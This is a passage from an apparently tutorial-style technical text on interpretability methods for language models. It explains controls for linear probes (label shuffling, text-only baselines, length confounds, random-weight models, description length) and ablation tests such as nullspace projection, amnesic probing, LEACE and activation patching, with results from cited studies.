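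Shuffling the labels can reveal such a leak, but only if each shuffled run repeats the whole pipeline. Suppose the researcher picks ten noise neurons with the real labels, then shuffles the labels and refits only the weights. The shuffled runs will score about 50% on held-out texts, so the original 88% will look like evidence of a real signal. If every shuffled run instead picks its own ten neurons from all 100 texts, it also reaches 88%, which exposes the mistake. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) states that a pipeline has a leak if it does better than chance on random labels. Another easy check from the same paper is to split one class at random into two halves and run the entire procedure on them, since there is no real difference to find.

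Shuffled runs also provide a p-value, the probability of a score at least as high as the real one if the labels had no connection with the activations:

p = (1 + number of shuffled runs that score at least as high) / (1 + number of shuffled runs)

*Learning to Read Out* (2026) points out that with 20 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. Reaching 0.001 takes 999 shuffles. If researchers report the best score from 32 layers, they have to compare it with the best score across the same layers in each shuffled run.

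When repeated runs select the same neurons, as in the BERT study described earlier, the selection could still be due to chance if the runs share most of their texts.

### Cues in the surface text

Shuffling breaks every connection between texts and labels, so it cannot show which one the probe uses. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) trained probes to recognise ten emotions, and its table of controls shows how much this limitation matters.

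| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Probe on the looked-up token vectors, before the first layer | 54.5% |
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | 54.6% |
| Layer 11, probe with an L1 penalty | 60.9% |
| Layer 11, probe with an L2 penalty | 63.6% |

TF-IDF turns a text into a list of word counts, giving less weight to words that appear in most texts. A logistic regression on these counts does not use the language model. The best probe scores 53 points higher than the control with shuffled labels, but only nine points higher than the regression on word counts.

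Word counts are enough to score well on some tasks. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), classifiers using only word counts reached AUCs of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxic text and on attempts to get around a model's safeguards, because such texts contain distinctive vocabulary. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) sorted questions into six levels of difficulty, and a classifier using only word counts was right 73% of the time, against 16.7% for guessing. A probe with an AUC of 0.95 on tasks like these may be a useful monitor, but the score is hardly evidence that the model represents anything beyond the words.

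*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports the margin between the probe's best layer and the strongest text-only baseline. This is a sensible default, but the margin overstates the probe's advantage if researchers use the test data to pick the best layer.

A probe can also beat word counts by using subtler features of the text that they miss. A more convincing test uses texts in which the obvious cues suggest the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) uses 220 such queries to test probes that predict which capabilities a request calls for. The probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for three text-only classifiers, one of which was based on a modern sentence-embedding model.

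A probe that beats a text-only classifier on average can still lose to it on some categories. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) trained probes to identify the kind of step a model is taking in its reasoning. The probes beat the text-only classifiers overall, but the text-only classifier did slightly better on steps that break a problem into parts, because the model's phrasing in those steps was so formulaic.

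#### Random projections

Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, used a text-only baseline and two other controls. Their probes predicted facts about the people in short stories with bad outcomes, such as whether someone acted intentionally or had a duty to prevent the harm. For the constructed stories, they tested each probe on a type of scenario missing from its training data.

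Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near chance in all five models. The real probes beat the text-only baseline at most layers in the three larger models (4 to 8 billion parameters), but less consistently in the two smallest.

The third control used a random matrix to reduce each activation to 64 numbers, each a random mixture of all the coordinates. The real probes generally did better than probes on these mixtures. Yu and colleagues stress that the score on the mixtures is not a chance level, because 64 random mixtures still hold much of the original information. The comparison measures how much of the score remains after compression.

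For a k-sparse probe, the matching control is to compare the best neurons with the best random mixtures of neurons, as Gurnee and colleagues did. The pool needs to contain as many mixtures as there are neurons, or the neurons will score higher merely because there are more to choose from.

The text-only baseline in this study used only the story. The main probes used an activation from just before the model's verdict, after the model had written out its reasoning, which may well state that someone acted on purpose. But probes on the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning, did slightly better on average (73.8% against 71.1%), so the written reasoning is unlikely to be the main source of the signal.

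#### A larger baseline can be a weaker one

A text-only baseline is useful only if it is strong, and adding features to it can make it weaker. Braun found this while studying benchmark contamination, where a model's training data include a test's questions. One way to look for contamination is to train a probe to separate the suspect questions from questions the model cannot have seen. But the probe can also use any difference in topic or style to separate the two sets.

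To allow for this, Braun trained a second classifier on nuisance features, which are differences unrelated to contamination. These features included averaged token vectors, character sequences, text length, the share of digits and punctuation, and the predictions of an unrelated model. Braun planned to subtract this classifier's accuracy from the probe's, and tried this on artificial activations with surface differences but no contamination, using a test that should give false alarms 5% of the time.

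| Nuisance features | Accuracy of the nuisance classifier | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 100% |
| 96 | 65.2% | 3.0% |
| 400 | 60.9% | 53.0% |
| 1,200 | 57.0% | 98.8% |

The nuisance classifier got worse as features were added because there were more weights to estimate from the same few hundred examples. This made the probe look better by comparison. Word-count baselines often have thousands of features, so they can have the same problem when labels are scarce. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the word-count AUC for toxicity was 0.904 with about 5,000 labels and 0.836 with 500. Researchers can guard against this by trying text-only baselines of several sizes and tuning the penalty of each as carefully as the probe's.

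Braun's own solution was to test how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer:

T = Σ w_ℓ (A_ℓ − B_ℓ), summed over all layers ℓ

Here A_ℓ is the probe's accuracy at layer ℓ, and B_ℓ is the accuracy of a probe that separates two groups of uncontaminated questions with different surface text. The weights w_ℓ sum to zero, so anything that changes accuracy equally at every layer cancels out, including the nuisance classifier's accuracy. In simulations, this kept the false alarm rate between 3% and 8%.

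Another problem arose on real Pythia models because B_ℓ depends on how one divides the uncontaminated questions, and that division is partly random. Across different divisions, the correction varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the scores of the shuffled-label runs. The one result that had looked significant went from p = 0.0075 to p = 0.0745 once Braun accounted for this variation. Even models that other researchers had contaminated on purpose showed no detectable effect.

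The second problem applies to every control in this section. A control score is an estimate from limited data, so the margin of error for "probe minus control" has to include the uncertainty in both scores.

### Position and length

With max pooling, a difference in length can produce a high AUC without any signal. Suppose positive texts have 400 tokens, negative texts have 100, and every token score is independent noise from the same distribution. In a pair with one text of each kind, the highest of the 500 scores is equally likely to belong to any token. It is therefore in the positive text with probability 400/500, which gives an AUC of 0.8.

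Ordinary shuffling doesn't reveal whether a probe relies on text length. It removes the connection between length and label, so the AUC drops to 0.5. A better control shuffles labels only among texts of similar length, which preserves that connection. In this example, that control also reaches an AUC of 0.8. Other options are to discard texts until both classes have the same distribution of lengths, as Braun recommends, or to use the number of characters as a classifier by itself, as in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026).

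Position causes similar trouble when each token has its own label. The probes of Mehrafarin and Konstas, described earlier, predict which activations from a model's reasoning lead to the correct answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how far along the model is. The researchers built two controls for this:

- **Random label per position:** Every activation at, say, the 40th token gets the same random label, whatever the question. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising positions.
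- **Shuffling within positions:** The real labels stay at their positions, but the researchers shuffle them among the questions. A probe can then do no better than predict the success rate of each position.

| Average AUC over 25 tasks | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Shuffled within positions | 0.552 | 0.532 |

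The last row is more relevant because it shows how much position helps predict the real labels. Position helps a little, but not nearly enough to explain the probes' scores. The probes beat this control in all 50 combinations of task and model. The narrowest margin was 0.042, for Qwen on questions about causes, where the probe was barely better than guessing.

The control does not rule out that the probe only recognises easy questions, whose activations probably lead to the correct answer more often. Such a probe would beat the shuffled labels even if it could not tell apart two activations from the same question. Computing the AUC separately within each question would show whether it can.

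Researchers can also test a probe on one part of the text at a time. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* divides each chain of reasoning into fifths. The probe's AUC for Qwen3-8B was between 0.92 and 0.97 in every fifth, so differences between early and late steps cannot account for its high score.

When the examples are individual words or tokens, a probe can score well by relying on frequency and spelling, just as it can rely on length and position when the examples are texts. *Learning to Read Out* studied categories of meaning in a small Pythia model throughout its training. It shuffled labels only among tokens that were alike in frequency, length, capitalisation and several other properties. It also trained a probe on these properties alone.

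### Models with random weights

The controls so far change the labels or the input to the classifier. Another control keeps the labels and replaces the trained model with a copy whose weights are random. Li and colleagues did this with GPT-2 on several tasks. The table shows the accuracy of a linear probe.

| Task | Trained GPT-2 | Random weights | Always the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
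| Part of speech | 89.6% | 38.8% | 12.6% |
| Type of name (person, company, date) | 87.8% | 29.8% | 15.9% |
| Role in the sentence (who did what to whom) | 77.4% | 48.0% | 33.4% |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 81.2% | 78.3% | 78.3% |

A probe on an untrained model does surprisingly well because the model's activations still depend on the text. Each token has its own random vector, and the residual stream passes that vector along, so the probe can learn which words tend to have which tag. In the last row, even the probe on the trained model is only three points better than always giving the same answer.

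A classifier trained on word counts may be considerably harder to beat than a probe on a random-weight model, because random layers scramble the words they pass on. A random-weight model therefore can't replace a text-only baseline.

Sparse autoencoders need this control too. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. The latents scored about as well on an automated interpretability rating as those from trained models. If a latent responds to a single word, its top examples will look consistent and its description will be clear, whether or not the model has learned anything. A clear description is therefore weak evidence that a latent reflects something the model learned in training. For a probe on SAE latents, the matching control is to train a second SAE on the random-weight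 model and select latents from it in the same way.

### Information and ease of extraction

A more basic objection is that probes cannot discover information in a model at all. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) made this argument in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. A frozen model computes its activations h from the text by a fixed procedure, so the activations cannot contain anything about a label y that was not already in the text:

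I(y; h) ≤ I(y; text)

Here I is mutual information. If different texts always produce different activations, no information is lost and the two sides are equal. This would hold at every layer, even in a model with random weights, so the question of whether a layer "contains" parts of speech would have the same answer everywhere. On this view, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can build, however complex, because it gives the best estimate of the information.

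The mathematics is correct, but mutual information ignores the effort needed to use the information. An encrypted letter contains the same information as the original, yet nobody can read it without the key. Probing is still informative as a measure of how easily a label can be extracted. A label that a linear probe can predict after 50 examples is more accessible than one that takes a large network and a million examples, even if the activations contain equal information about both. Monitors need accessible labels because they have to be small and often have few labeled examples to learn from.

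*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how easily a probe can extract labels from activations. For example, two people might both have the activations of 1,000 texts, but only one has the yes-or-no labels and wants to send them to the other in as few bits as possible. Without a probe, this takes 1,000 bits, one per label. With a probe, the sender first transmits some of the labels directly. Both people train the same probe on those labels, and the sender then needs to transmit only corrections to the probe's predictions.

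Suppose that, with layer A's activations, the probe needs 50 labels before its predictions are good enough to encode each remaining label in 0.2 bits. The total is 50 + 950 × 0.2 = 240 bits. With layer B's activations, it needs 500 labels to reach the same quality, for a total of 500 + 500 × 0.2 = 600 bits. The final accuracy is the same, but the label is much easier to extract from layer A.

A second version charges for the probe directly. Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace Chronicles*, write the total as

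L = −E[Σ log₂ p(y | h)] + KL(β ‖ γ)

The first term is the number of bits needed for the labels once the receiver has the probe, and the second is the number needed to describe the probe. The second term measures how far the probe's trained weights, described by a distribution β, depart from a simple starting assumption γ. The researchers chose a γ that favours weights near zero, so a probe with many large weights takes more bits to describe. They followed nine language tasks through the training of BERT-like models and divided each total by the total for the same model before training, when its weights were random. The ratio therefore measures how easily a probe can extract the information compared with this random-weight control.

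The idea also accounts for searching many neurons. In the earlier example with 10,000 noise neurons, the best neuron saves about 12 of the 100 bits needed for the labels. But telling the receiver which neuron to use takes log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits, so sending the labels directly takes fewer bits. The ten best neurons together save about 60 bits but take 111 bits to name. With enough examples, a real signal in a few neurons would save more bits than it takes to name them.

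The description length depends on γ. If γ favours probes with few neurons, a signal in an arbitrary direction will look hard to extract. A giveaway word can also let a label be sent in very few bits, so measuring description length does not replace a text-only baseline.

### A procedure for a k-sparse probe with pooling

The following steps apply the controls to a probe that selects k neurons and pools over tokens to label whole texts.

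1. **Split by text and fit the probe.** Keep all tokens of a text, and all texts from the same conversation or document, in the same fold. Use only the training folds to standardise the neurons, select them, and choose the layer, the pooling rule and k. If the held-out AUC is about 0.5, there is no evidence that k neurons carry the signal, though more neurons or another pooling rule might still reveal it.
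2. **Shuffle the labels of whole texts and repeat all of step 1, at least 199 times.** If the shuffled runs average clearly above 0.5, the pipeline has a leak, and the original score means nothing until the leak is fixed. If many shuffled runs score as high as the real one, chance is a sufficient explanation.
3. **Shuffle again, but only among texts of similar length.** If these runs come close to the real score, the probe may be detecting length. Max pooling makes this especially likely.
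4. **Train text-only classifiers on the same folds.** If one of them matches the probe, the probe may be detecting words. The next step is then a test set in which those words are missing or misleading. If the text-only classifiers fail there and the probe does not, word cues alone do not explain its score.
5. **If the label depends mostly on single words, give each word a random label and train again.** High accuracy means that the probe could have memorised the real labels too. Testing it on words that never appeared in training shows whether it did.
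6. **Repeat step 1 on a copy of the model with random weights, including the selection of neurons.** If the score is similar, the model's training contributed little to it. If it is much lower, and the probe also did better than the other controls, training has made the label easier to predict from a few neurons.

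## Ablation tests: does the model use what the probe reads?

A probe can pass every control in the previous section and still detect something the model never uses. Activations contain many by-products of the model's computation, and a probe can predict a label from them even if no later layer uses them. Researchers test whether the model uses a signal by ablating it, which means removing it while the model runs, and measuring how much the output changes.

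### Removing a neuron or a direction

Zero-ablation sets neuron j to zero, and mean-ablation sets it to its average value mⱼ over many texts:

Zero: h′ⱼ = 0

Mean: h′ⱼ = mⱼ

The choice between zero-ablation and mean-ablation matters if the neuron's usual values are far from zero. If a neuron always lies between 4 and 6, later layers have never received a 0 from it, and the model may fail just because the value is unfamiliar. Mean-ablation sets the neuron to about 5, which removes only the variation in its value between texts. For a neuron that is close to zero on most text, like the French neuron, the two methods do nearly the same thing.

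If the signal lies along a direction, researchers project the direction out. With ŵ as the probe's weights scaled to length 1,

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

Afterwards h′·ŵ is zero for every text, so the original probe gives all texts the same score. The mean version subtracts ((h − m)·ŵ)ŵ instead, where m is the average activation.

Making these edits in the probe's input tests what the probe uses, while making them in the running model tests what the model uses. In the earlier example, x₁ = s + n, x₂ = n, and the best probe is x₁ − x₂. Zeroing x₂ in the probe's input lowers the probe's accuracy from 100% to 69%, so the probe relies on x₂. But if the model's next layer uses only x₁, zeroing x₂ in the running model has no effect on that layer. The BERT patching experiment described earlier edited only stored activations, so it tested only the probe.

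### A new probe still finds the label

A common test is to project the probe's direction out of the activations as the model runs. If the model's accuracy falls sharply, researchers conclude that the model needs the information. If accuracy hardly changes, they conclude that it doesn't. Both conclusions assume that the ablation removed the information about the label from the layer.

In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) checked this assumption with small four-layer networks on three tasks. For parity, the network receives a string of zeros and ones and reports at each position whether the number of ones so far is odd. For bracket depth, it reports how many brackets are open. For the third task, it tracks the order of three objects through a series of shuffles. The networks were transformers, two versions of Mamba (a design that updates a running state instead of using attention) and two older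 recurrent designs. Each of the five designs was run on each task with four random seeds, for a total of 60 runs.

In each run, Jiang projected out the probe's direction and trained a new probe on what remained. In 58 of the 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's. Both exceptions were Mamba networks on parity, and only one differed by much. A probe for several classes has several directions, and a new probe could still recover the label after Jiang removed all of them.

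A two-coordinate example shows what this does to the test. Suppose a layer stores a yes-or-no label y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe happens to use the first coordinate. Projecting that coordinate out leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can use the second coordinate and do just as well. The effect on the model depends on which copy its later layers use:

- If they use the first copy, the model's accuracy collapses, although the layer still contains the label.
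- If they use the second copy, its accuracy stays the same, although the model depends on the label completely.

A large drop therefore doesn't show that losing the label caused the model to fail, and the model may still need the label even if there is no drop.

A large drop in accuracy is still evidence about the direction itself. On bracket depth, removing the probe's direction reduced the networks' accuracy by up to about a third, while removing random directions with similar variance reduced it by at most 0.4% in any of 32 comparisons. The networks were therefore sensitive to that direction in particular, rather than to the amount of variance removed.

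### Removing directions until no probe works

Iterative nullspace projection removes the label more thoroughly:

1. Train a linear probe for the label.
2. Project its direction out of all the activations.
3. Train a new probe on what remains.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than chance.
5. Project all the collected directions out of the activations in the running model, and measure its accuracy.

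In the two-copy example, this takes two rounds if the first probe uses one coordinate and the second uses the other, but real layers can take hundreds of rounds. Removing that many directions can harm a model regardless of what they contain, so researchers repeat the last step with a random subspace of the same dimension.

Jiang measured the harm as a relative loss:

(accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

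If a network's accuracy on parity falls from 98% to 60%, where chance is 50%, the relative loss is 0.38 / 0.48, or 0.79. The table includes two small pretrained language models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, which Jiang fine-tuned on the tasks. Each figure is an average over four seeds.

| Task and model | Directions removed | New probe's accuracy | Loss | Loss with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
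| Parity, small transformer | 96 of 128 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Parity, small Mamba | 72 of 128 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Parity, Pythia-160M | 140 of 768 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Parity, Mamba-130M | 255 of 768 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Bracket depth, small transformer | 100 of 128 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Bracket depth, Pythia-160M | 256 of 768 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Bracket depth, Mamba-130M | 256 of 768 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.10 |

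On parity, these results lead to the opposite conclusion from the simpler test. Removing a single direction lowered Pythia-160M's performance by at most 3.6% at any layer, and Mamba-130M's by 0.02% at the layer where the probe was most accurate. Among the small networks, removing a single direction lowered performance on parity and the shuffling task by 0% to 4.9%, while erasing the subspace lowered it by 0.78 to 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations of task and design. An appendix reports larger single-direction drops on parity, 19% for the small Mamba and 32% for the small transformer, so the contrast may be smaller than the main text implies.

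Parity is a good check on the method because the right answer is known in advance. The network has to output the same label that the probe predicts, so its late layers must contain that label in some form. The single-direction test gave the wrong answer here. The results are weak evidence about whether language models use the properties people usually probe for, because those properties are seldom the model's own output.

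The comparison is less clear on bracket depth because removing random directions did so much damage. The small transformer lost 0.83 after only 32 directions were removed, compared with 0.04 when the directions were random. But the recurrent designs already lost 0.14 and 0.28 when random subspaces of that size were removed.

Most of the erasures were also incomplete. Jiang capped the number of directions at 100 for the small networks and 256 for the pretrained models, and the probe fell to chance before the cap in only four of the 16 pretrained runs. Jiang therefore treats the pretrained losses as lower bounds on the loss from a complete erasure. These losses varied widely between seeds, with standard deviations of 0.35 for Pythia-160M and 0.19 for Mamba-130M on parity.

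In one run of the small Mamba on parity, the network still solved the task after 23 directions were erased from its last layer, although a new linear probe's accuracy there was only 0.514, about chance. No later layer could have rebuilt the label, so either it survived in a nonlinear form that the output stage could use, or the probes missed a linear trace. In either case, the probe's chance-level accuracy did not mean that the information was gone.

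### Amnesic probing

Jiang's tasks are artificial, but the method comes from work on ordinary language. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used iterative nullspace projection to remove grammatical properties from the 768-coordinate activations of BERT's final layer. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Before any removal, BERT was right 94% of the time, since the word was in its input.

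| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
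| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could easily predict where phrases start and end, but removing this information did not hurt BERT's predictions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation (0.085) with how much removing the property hurt predictions. Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, but the phrase boundary result shows that a high probe score doesn't mean the model uses the information at that layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

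In the first row, word accuracy fell by 87 points, but removing 738 random directions lowered it almost as much, because only 30 directions were left. The result therefore provides little evidence that BERT needs grammatical relations in particular. The gap between 61.9% and 89.7% for coarse parts of speech is much more convincing.

Elazar and colleagues used another control to check whether they had removed more than the property itself. They gave BERT the correct labels as an extra input and trained its output stage to use them. This restored word accuracy to 93% or more for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 74%. These figures somewhat overstate the recovery, because the extra training improved accuracy by 3 to 4 points even when nothing had been removed.

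When BERT had to guess a hidden word from context, removing coarse part-of-speech information mainly hurt its predictions of small function words. Accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In the sentences inspected, BERT's prediction changed from "and" to "rotate" and from "of" to "say".

Removing a property from one layer doesn't keep it out of later ones. The researchers erased coarse parts of speech from each of BERT's first seven layers in turn, leaving the input words unmasked. Probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points lower than on an unedited BERT. Many of the words could still be identified from the activations, so later layers could recompute the part of speech. A small drop in the model's accuracy after an early ablation may therefore mean only that later layers recovered the property.

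### LEACE makes a smaller cut

Iterative nullspace projection removes many more directions than necessary. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proved that, under cross-entropy or any other convex loss, a linear probe can do better than always giving the same prediction if and only if the classes have different average activations. Making the class means equal is therefore enough to erase a label from linear probes. The paper's method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), does this with the smallest average change to the activations.

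For a yes-or-no label, the general formula simplifies to

h′ = h − [w·(h − m) / (w·δ)] δ, with δ = μ₊ − μ₋ and w = Σ⁻¹δ

Here m is again the average activation, w is the LDA probe and δ is its activation pattern. LEACE measures the signal along w and subtracts it along δ.

In the two-neuron example, δ = (2, 0) and w = (2, −2), so the formula gives

(s + n, n) → (n, n)

This removes the signal and leaves the noise intact. Projecting out the best probe's direction, (1, −1), would instead give (s/2 + n, s/2 + n), which still contains the signal, and a new probe would be right 60% of the time. Projecting out δ gives (0, n), which removes the signal but also the noise in x₁, so the average squared change is 5 instead of 1. A real model may use that "noise" for something else, such as recognising legal language.

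"No linear probe" is a narrower claim here than it may seem. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be useful for ranking when the class means are equal. Suppose all negatives score 0, while three-quarters of the positives score 1 and the rest score −3. Both averages are 0, so logistic regression on this score would learn a weight of zero, yet the score has an AUC of 0.75. Researchers who check an erasure only by retraining a probe would miss this remaining signal.

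Belrose and colleagues repeated amnesic probing on BERT for parts of speech. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of iterative nullspace projection removed 360, and a probe still did better than always guessing the most common tag. The methods also gave different results for where the information matters. LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11, while iterative nullspace projection did the most damage at layer 6. Elazar and colleagues had also found the largest effect at layer 11 for visible words, after subtracting the damage from removing random directions. The peak at layer 6 was therefore probably a side effect of removing so many dimensions.

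Because each edit is small, LEACE can erase a label at every layer, which prevents later layers from restoring it. The researchers fitted the erasure for one layer, applied it, computed the next layer's activations from the edited ones, and repeated this through the last layer. Fitting all the layers in advance would not work because each edit changes what later layers receive. The table gives the loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better.

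| Model | No change | Random erasure | LEACE | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

The models depend on something that LEACE removed and random erasure did not. But the edited Pythia 12B did worse than predicting tokens from their frequencies alone. Losing parts of speech should not make a model that bad, so some of the damage probably comes from giving its layers activations they were never trained on. An older erasure method that ignores correlations between coordinates raised the loss of LLaMA 7B to 3.24. Researchers who used only that method would have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

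### The best layer to probe and the most fragile layer

Probe accuracy can also be a poor guide to where an ablation will do the most damage. Jiang removed the probe's direction at every layer of three pretrained models fine-tuned on bracket depth. Layer numbers start at 0.

| Model | Most accurate probe | Loss there | Most damaging ablation | Loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Layer 11 | 18.6% | Layer 7 | 30.2% |
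| Pythia-410M | Layer 22 | 3.8% | Layer 9 | 21.2% |
| Mamba-130M | Layer 23 | 0.7% | Layer 19 | 46.3% |

Each ablation removes a single direction, so it measures how fragile a layer is, not where the model needs the label. The largest losses had standard deviations of 19 to 23 percentage points. The gap also did not appear on parity or the shuffling task, where the most accurate probe and the most damaging ablation for Pythia-160M were both at the last layer.

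Choosing one "best" layer can produce misleading results. On bracket depth, the small networks' probes reached 100% at two to four consecutive layers, so the choice among them was arbitrary. For Mamba, two seeds gave layer 2, where ablation reduced performance by 12% to 14%, and two gave layer 3, where it caused no loss. Averaging the four results would have made this difference between layers look like variation between networks. Jiang recommends taking the earliest layer within half a percentage point of the best.

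### Converting standardised weights

A probe's direction can also be the wrong one to remove. Researchers often standardise the coordinates before training, so they have to divide each trained weight by that coordinate's standard deviation to get back to the original activations:

wⱼ (original) = wⱼ (standardised) / σⱼ

This is the correct conversion for the probe's score, but it gives very large weights to coordinates that barely vary. Suppose two coordinates have standard deviations of 1 and 0.01, and each has a standardised weight of 1. The converted weights are 1 and 100, so the direction points almost entirely along the second coordinate. Projecting out this direction leaves the first coordinate, and any signal in it, almost unchanged.

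Jiang found that the probe's direction for parity in Mamba-130M had no more variance than a random direction, so the 0.02% loss from ablating it didn't show whether the model used the label. Jiang disregards a single-direction ablation unless the direction has at least three times the variance of a random one.

The probe and the ablation must also use the same vector. In common software, a Mamba block returns its output separately from the running sum, and the model adds the two later. Storing only the running sum therefore gives the residual stream from one block earlier, which differs from the right one by over 90% of its length near either end of the network. When Jiang made this mistake in earlier work, pretrained Mamba seemed to have no fragile layer.

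### SAE latents that act before the last token

A probe on the last token cannot predict the effect of an ablation at earlier tokens. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) studied this in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* with SAE latents in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks included recalling capitals, doing simple arithmetic and completing antonyms. For each latent, the probe was a linear regression that predicted the log-probability of the correct answer from the projection of the last token's activation onto the latent's direction.

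If latent j has strength zⱼ at a token and adds the direction dⱼ to the reconstruction, ablating it changes the activation at that token by

Zero-ablation: −zⱼdⱼ

Mean-ablation: (rⱼ − zⱼ)dⱼ

where rⱼ is the latent's average strength. The rest of the activation, including the part the SAE fails to reconstruct, stays as it was. To estimate the effect on the answer, the researchers multiplied this edit by the gradient, which measures how quickly the log-probability changes as the activation moves in each direction, and added up the results over all tokens.

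Suppose a latent has strength 2 at the word "Turkey" and 0 at the last word. If the gradient along its direction at "Turkey" is −0.1, removing the latent should raise the log-probability by about 0.2. The probe's input at the last word does not change, so the probe predicts no effect.

The researchers first selected latents using a statistical test of how well their activity predicted the answer. For 29% to 37% of the latents selected on GPT-2 and the Gemma models, the probe predicted almost no effect, while the gradient predicted a noticeable one. In 212 of these 216 cases, the latent was never active at the last token. On Llama, this mismatch between probe and gradient occurred for only one of 23 latents.

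In tests that removed one latent at a time, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, and the probe did so in 17% to 35%. The probe's figure looks worse than random guessing partly because a prediction of zero counted as wrong. In one example, chosen afterwards, Gemma-2-9B completed the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the latent that the statistical test ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

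Averaging over tokens cut the share of latents for which the probe missed the edit to at most 2%, but the predicted effects were still several times too large. When a latent varies together with many other parts of the activation, a regression attributes their effects to it as well, whereas an ablation changes only that latent. The gradient is also limited, because it describes small changes. When Guo and colleagues pushed activations by five times a latent's highest observed strength, the gradient's estimate was off by more than half for most of the selected latents.

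### Patching can open an inactive pathway

Researchers can also patch the running model instead of deleting a signal. They save an activation from text A and insert it while the model processes text B. Jiang did this near the end of Mamba-130M on a parity task. Patching the whole activation restored 97.5% of the difference in the model's output, although removing the probe's direction there had barely hurt the model's performance.

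To patch only along a direction v of length 1, they use

h_B′ = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

If the model then answers as though it had received text A, it is tempting to conclude that v is where the model stores the relevant information. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can be wrong. In a small example of theirs, a network copies its input x through three hidden units:

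Hidden units: (x, 0, x)

Output: 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so only the third carries information from the input to the output. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The patch takes the difference between the inputs from the first unit and changes the output through the second, though neither unit contributes to the output normally.

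Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in the feed-forward blocks of most transformers. These blocks have more neurons than the residual stream has coordinates, so many combinations of neurons have no effect on the block's output. They studied GPT-2 on sentences that name two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before saying whom John gave something to, so the next word should be "Mary". They found a direction in a feed-forward layer that seemed to store the order of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. To test a direction, they suggest patching only the part of v that can affect the block's output. If most of the effect disappears, the direction is suspect. They consider patches to the residual stream less prone to the problem, and found a direction there that passed further checks.

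Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They argue that the test would also reject the third hidden unit, which everyone agrees the model uses. Part of that unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), has no effect on the output, because a change in the third unit can cancel one in the second. The remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), does affect the output, but patching with it gives only 1.8 instead of 5.

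That figure depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales it, and they expect this to make the result worse. But rescaling it to length 1 gives an output of 5, so the third unit passes the test. The suspect direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes, because its effective part points the same way. With only one output, the test cannot distinguish the two directions, so the example doesn't settle the dispute.

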